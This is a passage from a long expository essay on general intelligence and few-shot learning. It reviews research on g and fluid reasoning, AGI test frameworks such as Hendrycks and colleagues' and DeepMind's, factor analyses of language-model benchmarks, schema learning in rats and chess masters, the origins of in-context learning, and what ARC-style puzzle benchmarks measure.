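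Later studies gave mixed results. In 2008 Ann Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson compared Swedish-born adults with immigrants to Sweden from elsewhere in Europe and from outside it. Fluid reasoning again coincided with g within each group, but the correlation between the two fell to 0.83 when the groups were combined. They attributed this to the groups' different opportunities to learn what the knowledge tests asked about. Someone who moved to Sweden last year will know fewer Swedish words than someone born there who reasons equally well. This fits Cattell's theory that people build up knowledge by investing their fluid reasoning in learning.

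Carroll disagreed with Gustafsson. In 2003 he re-analysed results from a large American test battery and concluded that fluid reasoning was separate from g. Dora Matzke and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that many studies were too small to distinguish a perfect correlation from one slightly below it, so failing to find a difference between fluid reasoning and g does not prove that they are identical. Fluid reasoning seems to be very close to g among people with similar schooling and language, and less close otherwise.

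### Losing fluid reasoning but keeping a high IQ

Doctors had long puzzled over patients with frontal lobe damage who had normal or high IQs but could no longer organise their lives. In 1995 the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues tested three such patients. All three scored above 120 on the Wechsler test, the standard IQ test for adults, where the average is 100. They scored more than 20 points lower on a test by Cattell made up entirely of shape problems. Healthy people with similar Wechsler scores showed no such drop.

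The Wechsler test includes vocabulary and general knowledge, which the patients had acquired before the damage and mostly kept. Their results show that fluid reasoning can decline while crystallised knowledge remains, even though the two are correlated in healthy people. A standard IQ score can also hide a serious loss of fluid reasoning, the ability most like few-shot learning.

This makes the normal IQ of H.M., the patient who could form almost no new lasting memories, less convincing evidence than it first seems that he could still grasp new problems. He did, however, follow the instructions for many unfamiliar laboratory tasks over the following decades. If he could grasp new problems, he had roughly the opposite problem to Duncan's patients, who retained what they knew but had trouble working things out.

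Duncan's patients aren't examples of general intelligence without few-shot learning. They still solved some of the problems about shapes, so their fluid reasoning was reduced but not absent, and they had learned what they knew with healthy brains. A patient who had never been able to learn from a few examples would be a better test. But such a patient would probably have serious difficulties in many other areas, and it would be hard to tell which difficulties caused the others.

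### Whether g causes anything

Positive correlations between test scores don't require a single cause, but Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy used in every test. If he was right, few-shot learning might depend on the same resource as memory, vocabulary and other abilities.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can correlate without any general ability, because the tests may draw on some of the same mental processes. Suppose two tests each draw on 20 small processes and have ten in common. If people's strengths in the different processes are unrelated and every process counts equally, the scores will have a correlation of 10/20, or 0.5.

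Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a modern version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They propose that every test uses both processes specific to its subject, such as handling words or shapes, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests of fluid reasoning use executive processes the most, but many other tests also use them to a smaller degree. This would explain why fluid reasoning correlates so strongly with g, without assuming that either is a single thing in the brain.

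Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. Abilities may help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and more reading adds to the vocabulary. In their simulations, abilities that started out unrelated became positively correlated as they developed, even though nothing in the model corresponded to g.

In both theories, g summarizes abilities without causing them, as a price index summarizes prices without setting them. The correlations alone don't show which account is right, because all of them predict positive correlations. If g is only a summary, engineers can't build it directly, and a machine that finds rules well may lack the other abilities that accompany rule-finding in people.

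Factor analysis also detects only abilities that vary between people. Every car in a race has wheels, so wheels explain none of the differences in speed, but no car could race without them. Nearly all adults can learn a simple card game from one demonstration. That shared ability could be essential to human intelligence but contribute almost nothing to g. Studies of g therefore provide more evidence about why some people outperform others than about what any intelligent system must have.

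### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the CHC model into a test for machines. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. The percentages below are the paper's scores for two OpenAI models on each ability, where the maximum is 10 per cent.

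| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning, the paper's version of fluid reasoning, accounts for the largest single gain between the two models. Five of its ten points are for abilities other than few-shot learning, namely deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, and GPT-5 earned all five. The other five points are the closest to few-shot learning, and GPT-5 earned two of them. Four are for induction, meaning the discovery of a rule, and one is for adaptation, tested with a card-sorting game in which the player infers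 the rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule then changes without warning.

Long-term memory storage is the category that covers lasting learning. One sample task is to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Neither model earned any points in this category. Hendrycks and colleagues call this weakness a kind of amnesia.

Under this definition, some few-shot learning is necessary for AGI, because a system that failed both induction and adaptation could score at most 95 per cent. It is far from sufficient, because those two abilities together are worth only 5 per cent. To get full marks for induction, a system must do at least as well as the top tenth of people on matrices problems, both in pictures and described in words. Many well-educated adults would fall short of that and so score below 100 per cent, even though that score is supposed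 to represent them.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately give fluid reasoning the same weight as every other ability, even though it is closely related to g. They note that fluid reasoning predicts people's performance on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, and they use equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

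These scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026, although AI had advanced a great deal by then. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, whose games Hendrycks and colleagues relate to their adaptation test. A new assessment would probably produce quite different scores, at least for reasoning.

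### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide general intelligence into ten faculties. The CHC abilities come from differences between people's test scores, but this list draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, so it can include faculties that nearly everyone has. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

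Few-shot learning is even more spread out here than in the CHC model. Forming a new concept belongs to learning, drawing a general conclusion from observations belongs to reasoning, and working memory belongs to executive functions. Fluid reasoning is a type of problem solving, which the team describes as relying heavily on planning, reasoning and in-context learning. A test with grid puzzles would thus involve at least four of the ten faculties, and a low score would not show which one caused it, so the team wants some tests that isolate each faculty.

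The DeepMind team would give every system and a large, representative sample of adults the same private tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms, rather than adding up points. A system might beat 95 per cent of people at reasoning and 20 per cent at learning, and the results would show both figures. Hendrycks and his co-authors count speed among their ten abilities, but the DeepMind team measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

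The two proposals also treat workarounds differently. A model that can't store anything permanently might keep a searchable file of notes instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such uses of one strength to hide a weakness "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes rather than how, and want to test the whole system with its built-in tools. They accept that this can make the results harder to interpret, since a model that looks up a historical date has not shown that it remembers the date.

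The DeepMind approach seems more useful to an employer, because a clerk who relies on a good notebook can still do the job well. For predicting how a system will cope with unfamiliar work, it matters more whether the notes can do everything a memory does. The DeepMind framework is so far a plan for testing, with no results yet. When Burnell and colleagues introduced it in March 2026, they also announced a public competition to design the missing tests. They considered the gaps in testing especially large for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

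### Whether AI abilities group like human ones

A test is called a working-memory test because of how people perform on it. Aguilera Briones points out that a standard procedure makes a human test repeatable but doesn't show that the test measures the same thing in an AI. In a common test, people hear a list of digits and repeat it forwards or backwards. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a text version to 54 open-weight language models in *CogBattery*. On nine digits forwards, the models were right 75 per cent of the time and people 33 per cent. On three digits backwards, the models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent. The digits stayed visible in the models' input, so the forward version required only copying.

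Researchers can look for factors in AI scores by treating models as people and benchmarks as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. A single factor usually dominates, often more strongly than g does in people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure was almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

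This factor may have little to do with g. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, language models get better at most things as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When he accounted for size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the scores better.

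Other results suggest that size and age are only part of the explanation. After Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, one factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the differences among 19 models. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, the main factor had a correlation of about 0.8 with size and accounted for 39 per cent of the differences. Removing the effect of size lowered its share to 27 per cent. The fact that most models learn from much the same text could explain some of what remains.

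Hou and colleagues also tested whether the models' abilities group as human abilities do. They sorted 13 tasks into working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning and metacognition, and used a model's scores on some tasks to predict its scores on others. Knowing the groups did not reliably improve the predictions. Of about 600,000 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, almost 15 per cent did at least as well. Converting the tasks to text changed what some of them measure, which weakens this result as evidence against human-like abilities. The team also compared the strength of the grouping in people and models, using two sets of human data. On five of the tasks, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. On three others, the grouping was reliably stronger in people under only two of the three ways of scoring a word-recognition test.

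Krakauer sees signs that AI abilities are becoming less closely correlated. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length, it accounted for 64 per cent. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. He also removed the main factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation. But removing what five tests have in common makes the remaining correlations average roughly −0.25 even if nothing is specialised, and his averaged −0.24. Better evidence of specialisation is that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

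None of Krakauer's five benchmarks was designed to test learning a new task. They cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science, so they mostly measure the knowledge and skills models already have. His factor therefore can't show whether few-shot learning correlates with other abilities in AI models. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which is more relevant to that question, reports a single factor behind the scores of 83 models in six areas of creativity. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning. Models that reason equally well on unfamiliar problems can apparently still differ in creativity, though their size or training may explain part of that difference.

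Any such pattern also depends on which systems researchers include. Suppose three language models score 20, 50 and 80 per cent on grid puzzles and 30, 50 and 70 per cent on general knowledge. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Adding two programs that can only solve puzzles, and that score 60 and 76 per cent on them and zero on general knowledge, lowers the correlation to 0.04. Those puzzle scores are about as high as those of the better specialised solvers of ARC-AGI version 1. This problem doesn't arise with people, because nobody's abilities are limited to solving grid puzzles.

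## Whether few-shot learning produces other abilities or results from them

People who are good at finding rules also tend to know a lot. Quick learners may gain more knowledge from the same lessons, or people who know a lot may find something familiar in every new task. If few-shot learning produces the other abilities, a machine that engineers build to have it may go on to acquire the rest, but building it directly may achieve little if it results from those abilities.

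### Fluid reasoning as an investment

Cattell thought reasoning comes first. In his investment theory, people use fluid reasoning to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallised knowledge. A girl who grasps fractions in one lesson can spend the next on percentages, while her classmate is still struggling with fractions. What people learn also depends on interest, memory, teaching and time, so two people who reason equally well may know quite different things at 30 if one read history and the other repaired engines.

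Investment theory predicts that among children who know the same amount today, the better reasoners will know more next year. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Pupils' reasoning did not significantly predict how much their knowledge grew, though a sample of that size could miss a small effect. Pupils who enjoyed thinking hard did improve more at reasoning. Among earlier studies that followed young people over time, Scherrer and colleagues found three in which better reasoners gained more knowledge and one in which they gained less. They call the evidence for investment theory and its successors largely inconclusive.

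Knowledge might also improve reasoning, as mutualism proposes. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, gave a matrices test and a vocabulary test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about 18 months later. They modelled each person's gain in reasoning as

$$\Delta\,\text{reasoning} = \beta \cdot \text{reasoning} + \gamma \cdot \text{vocabulary}$$

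plus a constant and whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number β shows how the starting level of reasoning affects the gain, and is usually negative because high scorers have less room to improve. The number γ shows whether a larger vocabulary adds anything. A matching equation describes gains in vocabulary. Investment theory expects only reasoning to help vocabulary, while mutualism expects help in both directions. The mutualist model fitted best, and the direction Cattell had emphasised was the weaker one. The standardised effect was 0.14 for reasoning on gains in vocabulary and 0.20 for vocabulary on gains in reasoning. These effects are small, accounting for about 2 and 4 per cent of the differences in gains.

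Even these small effects may not be real. Suppose nobody's abilities change between the tests, and each person's scores differ only by luck. Two teenagers both score 100 on reasoning, but one scores 115 on vocabulary and the other 100. Because the two abilities are correlated, the first teenager probably reasons better than her score suggests. If the correlation is 0.5 between the two tests and 0.8 between the reasoning test and its repeat, she will on average score two points higher than the other teenager on the repeat. The difference would wrongly suggest that her vocabulary had improved her reasoning, with a standardised effect of 0.21.

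*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) raises this kind of doubt about Kievit's result and about a newer study of 160 Chinese primary-school children. The newer study measured reasoning and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, three times and concluded that each helps the other grow. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. The original type of model again suggested that associative learning helps reasoning. Two models that ran time backwards pointed the opposite way, another showed no effect in either direction, and one without any direct influence between the abilities also fitted well. The two abilities could still influence each other, but these data can't establish that they do.

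Natural experiments offer better evidence that reasoning depends partly on experience. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, separated the effect of months at school from that of age in 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Schooling improved fluid reasoning and working memory as well as crystallised knowledge. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic differences between people as another natural experiment and found that intelligence and education each affect the other. An extra year of education raised intelligence by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points.

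Investment theory alone doesn't easily explain these results, because schooling increases the ability that pupils are supposed to invest. But the results don't show that knowledge causes the increase, because schools also teach children to concentrate and give them a lot of practice at solving problems on paper.

### What a chess master sees

Laboratory experiments can more tightly control what people know. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The players then tried to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game boards with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

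Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters have ordinary short-term memories that hold about five items. For a beginner, each item is a single piece, but for a master it may be a familiar group of four or five pieces, such as a castled king with its pawns. Five such groups cover 20 or more pieces.

With only three players, the experiment could not detect a small difference on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players recalled more than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 study. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on random boards, compared with about five more on real ones. Stronger players probably do better on random boards because a few familiar groups of pieces appear there by chance. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations,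 programs that had learned more groups also recalled more of the random positions. The effect also occurs outside chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, a meta-analysis, reports an average correlation of 0.41 between expertise and memory for random material.

Fluid reasoning seems to help people become good at chess. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between fluid reasoning and chess skill among young players, but only 0.11 among adults. Investment theory predicts roughly this pattern, since reasoning should matter most before a player has learned many chess patterns. Strong reasoners may also be more likely to take up chess or stay with it.

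The chess experiments are indirect evidence about few-shot learning, because they tested how well people remember a board, not how well they learn a task. They show that knowledge can greatly increase how much someone takes in from a single brief look, and a learner who takes in more from each example should need fewer examples.

### Rats that learned a new place in one trial

Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation*, trained rats to match six food flavours to six places in an arena. A rat tasted one flavour and then had to dig for more of the same food in the matching place. The rats needed weeks to learn the six pairs. The researchers then gave them one trial with each of two new flavours in two new places, and the rats remembered both pairs the next day.

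Psychologists call such an organised body of knowledge a schema. In a related experiment, rats trained in an arena where the pairs kept changing never formed a schema and failed to learn new pairs in a single trial. They knew the arena and the procedure, so familiarity with both was not enough for single-trial learning.

A schema can take a lot of training to build. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, a 2026 study with a similar design, rats learned six pairs in an eight-armed maze, with 18 trials a day for 30 days. They improved from 18 per cent correct on the first day to 56 per cent on the tenth, mainly by learning general rules such as not returning to an arm they had visited in the same trial. Someone who saw only the rats' later, fast learning would not know that it depended on 540 earlier trials.

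Even with prior knowledge, the rats needed the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for forming memories, to learn. Two days after the rats had learned the new pairs, Tse's team removed the hippocampus from some of them. Those rats remembered the new pairs as well as the old ones, but could not learn any more, even though their schema was intact.

The amnesic patient H.M., whose 1953 operation removed much of his hippocampus, did slightly better. In 2004 Brian Skotko and colleagues gave him the same crosswords on several days in a row. He improved on clues that linked something he could have known before the operation to something more recent, such as polio to the later vaccine, but not on clues where both parts were recent. One patient can't settle much, but H.M. seems to have learned a little when he could connect new information to what he already knew.

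### Physics, psychology, parts and causes

Schemas about mazes help only in mazes, yet people learn quickly in many areas. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman attribute this to a few kinds of very general knowledge and ways of using it:

- Intuitive physics includes the expectation that objects persist and don't pass through one another.
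- Intuitive psychology includes the expectation that people and animals have goals.
- Composition means building new ideas from familiar parts, as someone does on first seeing a scooter with a seat.
- Causal models represent how something came about as well as what it looks like.

They add that people learn how to learn, so each task can prepare them for the next. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the physics and psychology are innate or learned in infancy.

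An earlier program by Lake and two colleagues uses composition and a causal model to recognise an unfamiliar letter from one example. It has to find the same letter among 20 in someone else's handwriting. To do this, it works out which pen strokes could have produced the letter and in what order, using strokes it has learned from 30 other alphabets. It made mistakes 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people.

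Lake and his co-authors gave the example of a neural network that lacked these ingredients and played the Atari game Frostbite, in which a player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. A person can guess at once that the igloo is probably the goal and that the water is dangerous.

That comparison predates EfficientZero, a 2021 program whose median score across 26 Atari games slightly exceeded the human level after about two hours of play on each. It remained far below people on Frostbite. Its designers gave it no intuitive physics or psychology. It learned a model of each game and used the model to plan, so it had something like one of the ingredients, although nobody had supplied the model's content.

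### Few-shot learning from predicting text

Language models acquired few-shot learning without anyone building in the ingredients. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict the next token in a large and varied collection of text. GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers correctly 34 per cent of the time without examples, and 80 per cent of the time with a few dozen solved examples in the input. Few of the sums appeared in its training text, so it had not simply memorised them.

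Training a model to predict text encourages it to learn from few examples because documents contain patterns specific to them. A price list has a format, a novel has a character whose name appears in no other text, and a quiz alternates questions with answers. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better.

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested which properties of training data lead to in-context learning. They replaced text with sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and trained networks to predict the last label. In-context learning appeared when the same characters recurred close together, as names do in a news story, and when there were many different characters, most of them rare. It was also stronger when a character's label varied between sequences, much as the meaning of "bank" varies between documents. When there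 were few characters and they were spread evenly, the networks memorised the labels in their weights and could not use new ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop in-context learning from the same sequences, so the data alone do not explain it.

Variety also matters when the tasks are mathematical. In a 2023 paper, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained networks to work out a hidden formula from up to 16 examples. Networks trained on a small set of formulas treated every new formula as if it came from that set. When the number of training formulas rose to between about 16,000 and 33,000, the networks began to learn new formulas nearly as well as a standard statistical method designed for the purpose.

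In-context learning does not require broad knowledge in the everyday sense. In 2025 Nathan Breslow and colleagues tested Evo 2, a model trained to predict DNA sequences, on simple pattern-finding tasks written in the letters of DNA. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples in its input, as a language model's does. In-context learning therefore seems to depend more on varied, patterned data than on knowledge of the world, though broad knowledge probably affects which tasks a model can learn this way.

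Stored knowledge can displace in-context learning. In experiments with labelled characters, in-context learning sometimes appeared early and then faded as training continued, because the network came to rely on labels stored in its weights. In 2025, Aaditya Singh and colleagues examined the inner workings of such networks and found that the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning shared parts with it, and that in-context learning could not emerge quickly without that strategy. The two strategies promoted each other's development at first but later competed.

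### Where learning from the input breaks down

If training data produce in-context learning, gaps in the data should limit it. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* with Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid. Every row and column must contain each number from one to six once, and each puzzle world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One such rule makes every number in row 6 three higher than the number above it in row 1, starting again from one after six. They trained three versions of a small network on 500 worlds. The first saw two solved puzzles from the same world before each new puzzle, the second received the extra rules in symbols, and the third received no information about them. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each version solved completely.

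| What was new in the test | Two solved examples | Rules in symbols | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of familiar rules | 95 | 99 | 65 |
| Pairing of rules never seen together | 82 | 68 | 63 |
| Rule whose parts had appeared together in training | 91 | 79 | 57 |
| Rule with parts that had never appeared together | 65 | 35 | 52 |

In the bottom row, the puzzles include rules that link two columns, but the network had trained on links between rows and never between columns. Examples still helped, but much less. Symbols made performance worse, perhaps because a network that always receives the correct rules never learns to work them out from the grid. When Gangloff and Hůla hid the symbols in half of the training puzzles, accuracy in this hardest case rose from 35 to 59 per cent.

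Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, blame such failures on the design of neural networks, which does not guarantee that a network able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". They therefore regard extra training as a patch. The results from the Sudoku-like worlds count against the strong form of this view, because the same network improved from 35 to 79 per cent with symbols, and from 65 to 91 per cent with examples, once its training included other links between columns. But Eponon and colleagues are right that the network had to learn from data what its design did not guarantee. People seem to need less help of this kind, since someone who understands links between rows would hardly need to practise on columns.

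The kind of data a model is trained on also determines which tasks it learns quickly. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, compared a model trained on video with a language model of similar size by training small additions to each on the same tasks. This changes weights, unlike in-context learning. After 100 examples of finding a route between two points on a grid, the video model produced a connected path 87 per cent of the time and the language model about 20 per cent. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because its training text contained a lot of chess. Each model learned fastest where its earlier experience was most relevant, as the master did with real chess positions.

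### A sign, an ingredient or both

If broad experience produces few-shot learning, the ability may be a sign of general intelligence without contributing to it, as a large vocabulary is a sign of wide reading. A developer could then produce few-shot learning without general intelligence by training a system on thousands of tasks like those in the test, just as someone could memorise a dictionary without being well read. The small programs that learn grid puzzles and nothing else show that this is possible.

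Few-shot learning could result from other abilities and still contribute to general intelligence, however. A better test than tracing its origin is to remove it and see what else is lost. The networks in which in-context learning faded came close to this experiment. They still labelled familiar characters well but could no longer use new labels. Few-shot learning had become unnecessary for a fixed set of tasks, but nothing had replaced it for new ones.

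Few-shot learning and other abilities can also produce each other over time. Suppose a learner needs 100 examples for its first skill, and each skill it masters reduces the number it needs for the next by 5 per cent. The twenty-first skill takes about 36 examples and the sixty-first takes about five. By then, the 60 skills it has mastered have made it a few-shot learner, which lets it learn the next 60 quickly. The question of which came first has no single answer, although one can still ask what made a particular skill easy to learn. The example assumes that the skills are related, since learning 60 card games might make the next card game easy to learn but not help with cooking.

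In people, this cycle can continue throughout life. A language model with fixed weights doesn't complete it. Training gives the model the ability to learn from few examples, but learning 60 skills in earlier conversations doesn't make the sixty-first easier to learn. If developers train the next version on records of successful work, the learning does build on itself, but only when they retrain.

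## What static puzzle benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence that AI systems have become better at few-shot learning comes from their scores on versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI. But learning the rule from the demonstrations is only one of several things a solver has to do.

### One puzzle, step by step

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss a version 1 puzzle with three-by-three grids. Every row of the input has one grey cell. In the output, the whole row is red if the grey cell was on the left, yellow if it was in the middle and green if it was on the right. A solver has to:

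1. See the grid as three rows with a grey cell in each. People look at a picture, but most AI systems receive rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.
2. Keep several grids in mind while comparing them.
3. Expect that a row can act as a unit and that position can matter.
4. Propose a rule.
5. Check the rule against every demonstration.
6. Apply it to the test grid.
7. Write the answer with every cell correct.

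Few-shot learning consists mainly of proposing a rule and checking it, with help from priors about rows and positions. A correct answer shows that the solver found some way to reach the right grid, but the solver may have remembered the puzzle or used a wrong rule that happened to work.

A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. If each of the seven steps independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the solver gets about 70 per cent of puzzles right. Another solver could do six steps perfectly, misread 30 per cent of the grids and get the same score, although nothing is wrong with its few-shot learning. Small copying errors also lower scores, especially on large grids. A solver that writes each cell correctly 99.9 per cent of the time will write 99 per cent of three-by-three grids without error, but only 41 per cent of the largest grids, which have 900 cells.

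### Seeing the puzzle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning. They used three sets of picture puzzles, including Mini-ARC, a version of ARC-AGI with smaller grids. In the ordinary test, the model received all of a puzzle's pictures at once. In the other, it first described each picture in words without seeing the rest, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule. It then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

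The descriptions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Mini-ARC from 8 to 20 per cent. In another set of puzzles, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, improved on these from 22 to 34.5 per cent with its own descriptions, and to 82.5 per cent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93 per cent on its own, so better descriptions closed most of the gap between the two models.

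Wang and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Without descriptions, the model failed 44 puzzles, and 39 of those failures began with a misread grid. With descriptions, it failed 37, and 24 began that way. This method probably overstates how much perception matters, because a model that misreads a grid might also have failed at the reasoning if it had read the grid correctly. Reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13 when GPT-4o was given descriptions.

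Descriptions can also lose information. *Position* (2025) argues that some visual tasks are hard to put into words, so a model that reasons from a description may lack spatial details it needs. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from the descriptions.

Models can do far better when the grids are given as text rather than images. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC-AGI format. OpenAI's o3 got 77 per cent of the answers right with text and 6 per cent with images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66 to 4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 60 to 5 per cent. With images, the models often got even the size of the grid wrong. When o3 could write and run programs, some of which analysed the images, its score on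 images rose to 29 per cent. An earlier paper, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), found that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

In its own tests, ARC Prize gives language models the puzzles as text, so trouble with images explains little of their low scores in earlier years. But finding a two-dimensional pattern in a string of digits is also a perceptual problem, and Wang and colleagues point out that people find the puzzles much harder in that form. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' small model, which treats each puzzle as a picture, does so well.

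### Right answers from unintended rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) organises its puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and counting. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, so a solver has to use the same idea in varied settings. Moskvichev and colleagues made the puzzles easy for people because they worried that the original ARC puzzles might be too difficult to be useful.

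In the 2025 experiments, Beger and colleagues asked each model to draw the answer and state its rule. They judged whether the rule captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or failed to fit them. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour of a row. Claude chose the second-smallest of the least common numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

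When the models were given the puzzles as text, 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini and 19 per cent for Claude. For people it was 7 per cent, or 9 per cent leaving out the rules the team could not classify. The models' stated rules seem a reasonable guide to how they reached their answers, since more than 90 per cent of the grids the team examined matched the stated rules.

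Scores can also miss cases where a model finds the intended rule but gives the wrong answer. When given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the test grids but drew only 29 per cent correctly. When given them as text, Claude stated the intended rule in about 30 per cent of its wrong answers.

Some of o3's errors on ConceptARC probably come from trouble writing out the grid. In one group of puzzles, the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else. Given the puzzles as text, along with programming tools, o3 got 47 per cent of these right, compared with 89 per cent for people. People had a button that copied the input grid, so they did not have to reproduce it cell by cell. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80 per cent and people 61 per cent.

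A model can infer an unintended rule without failing at few-shot learning. Gemini's and Claude's rules both fitted the demonstrations. The models received numbers where people saw colours, and the demonstrations don't show that the order of the numbers is irrelevant. People might take the same shortcuts if they saw only digits, but Beger and colleagues did not test this. Static puzzles therefore partly measure how closely a solver's priors match the designers'. The mismatch still matters in practice, because a rule that depends on the colour codes fails when the codes change.

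### Using a rule more than once

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

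If the model had an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. It seems to have learned some rules reliably and others only partly, though slips in writing out the grids may account for some of the failures.

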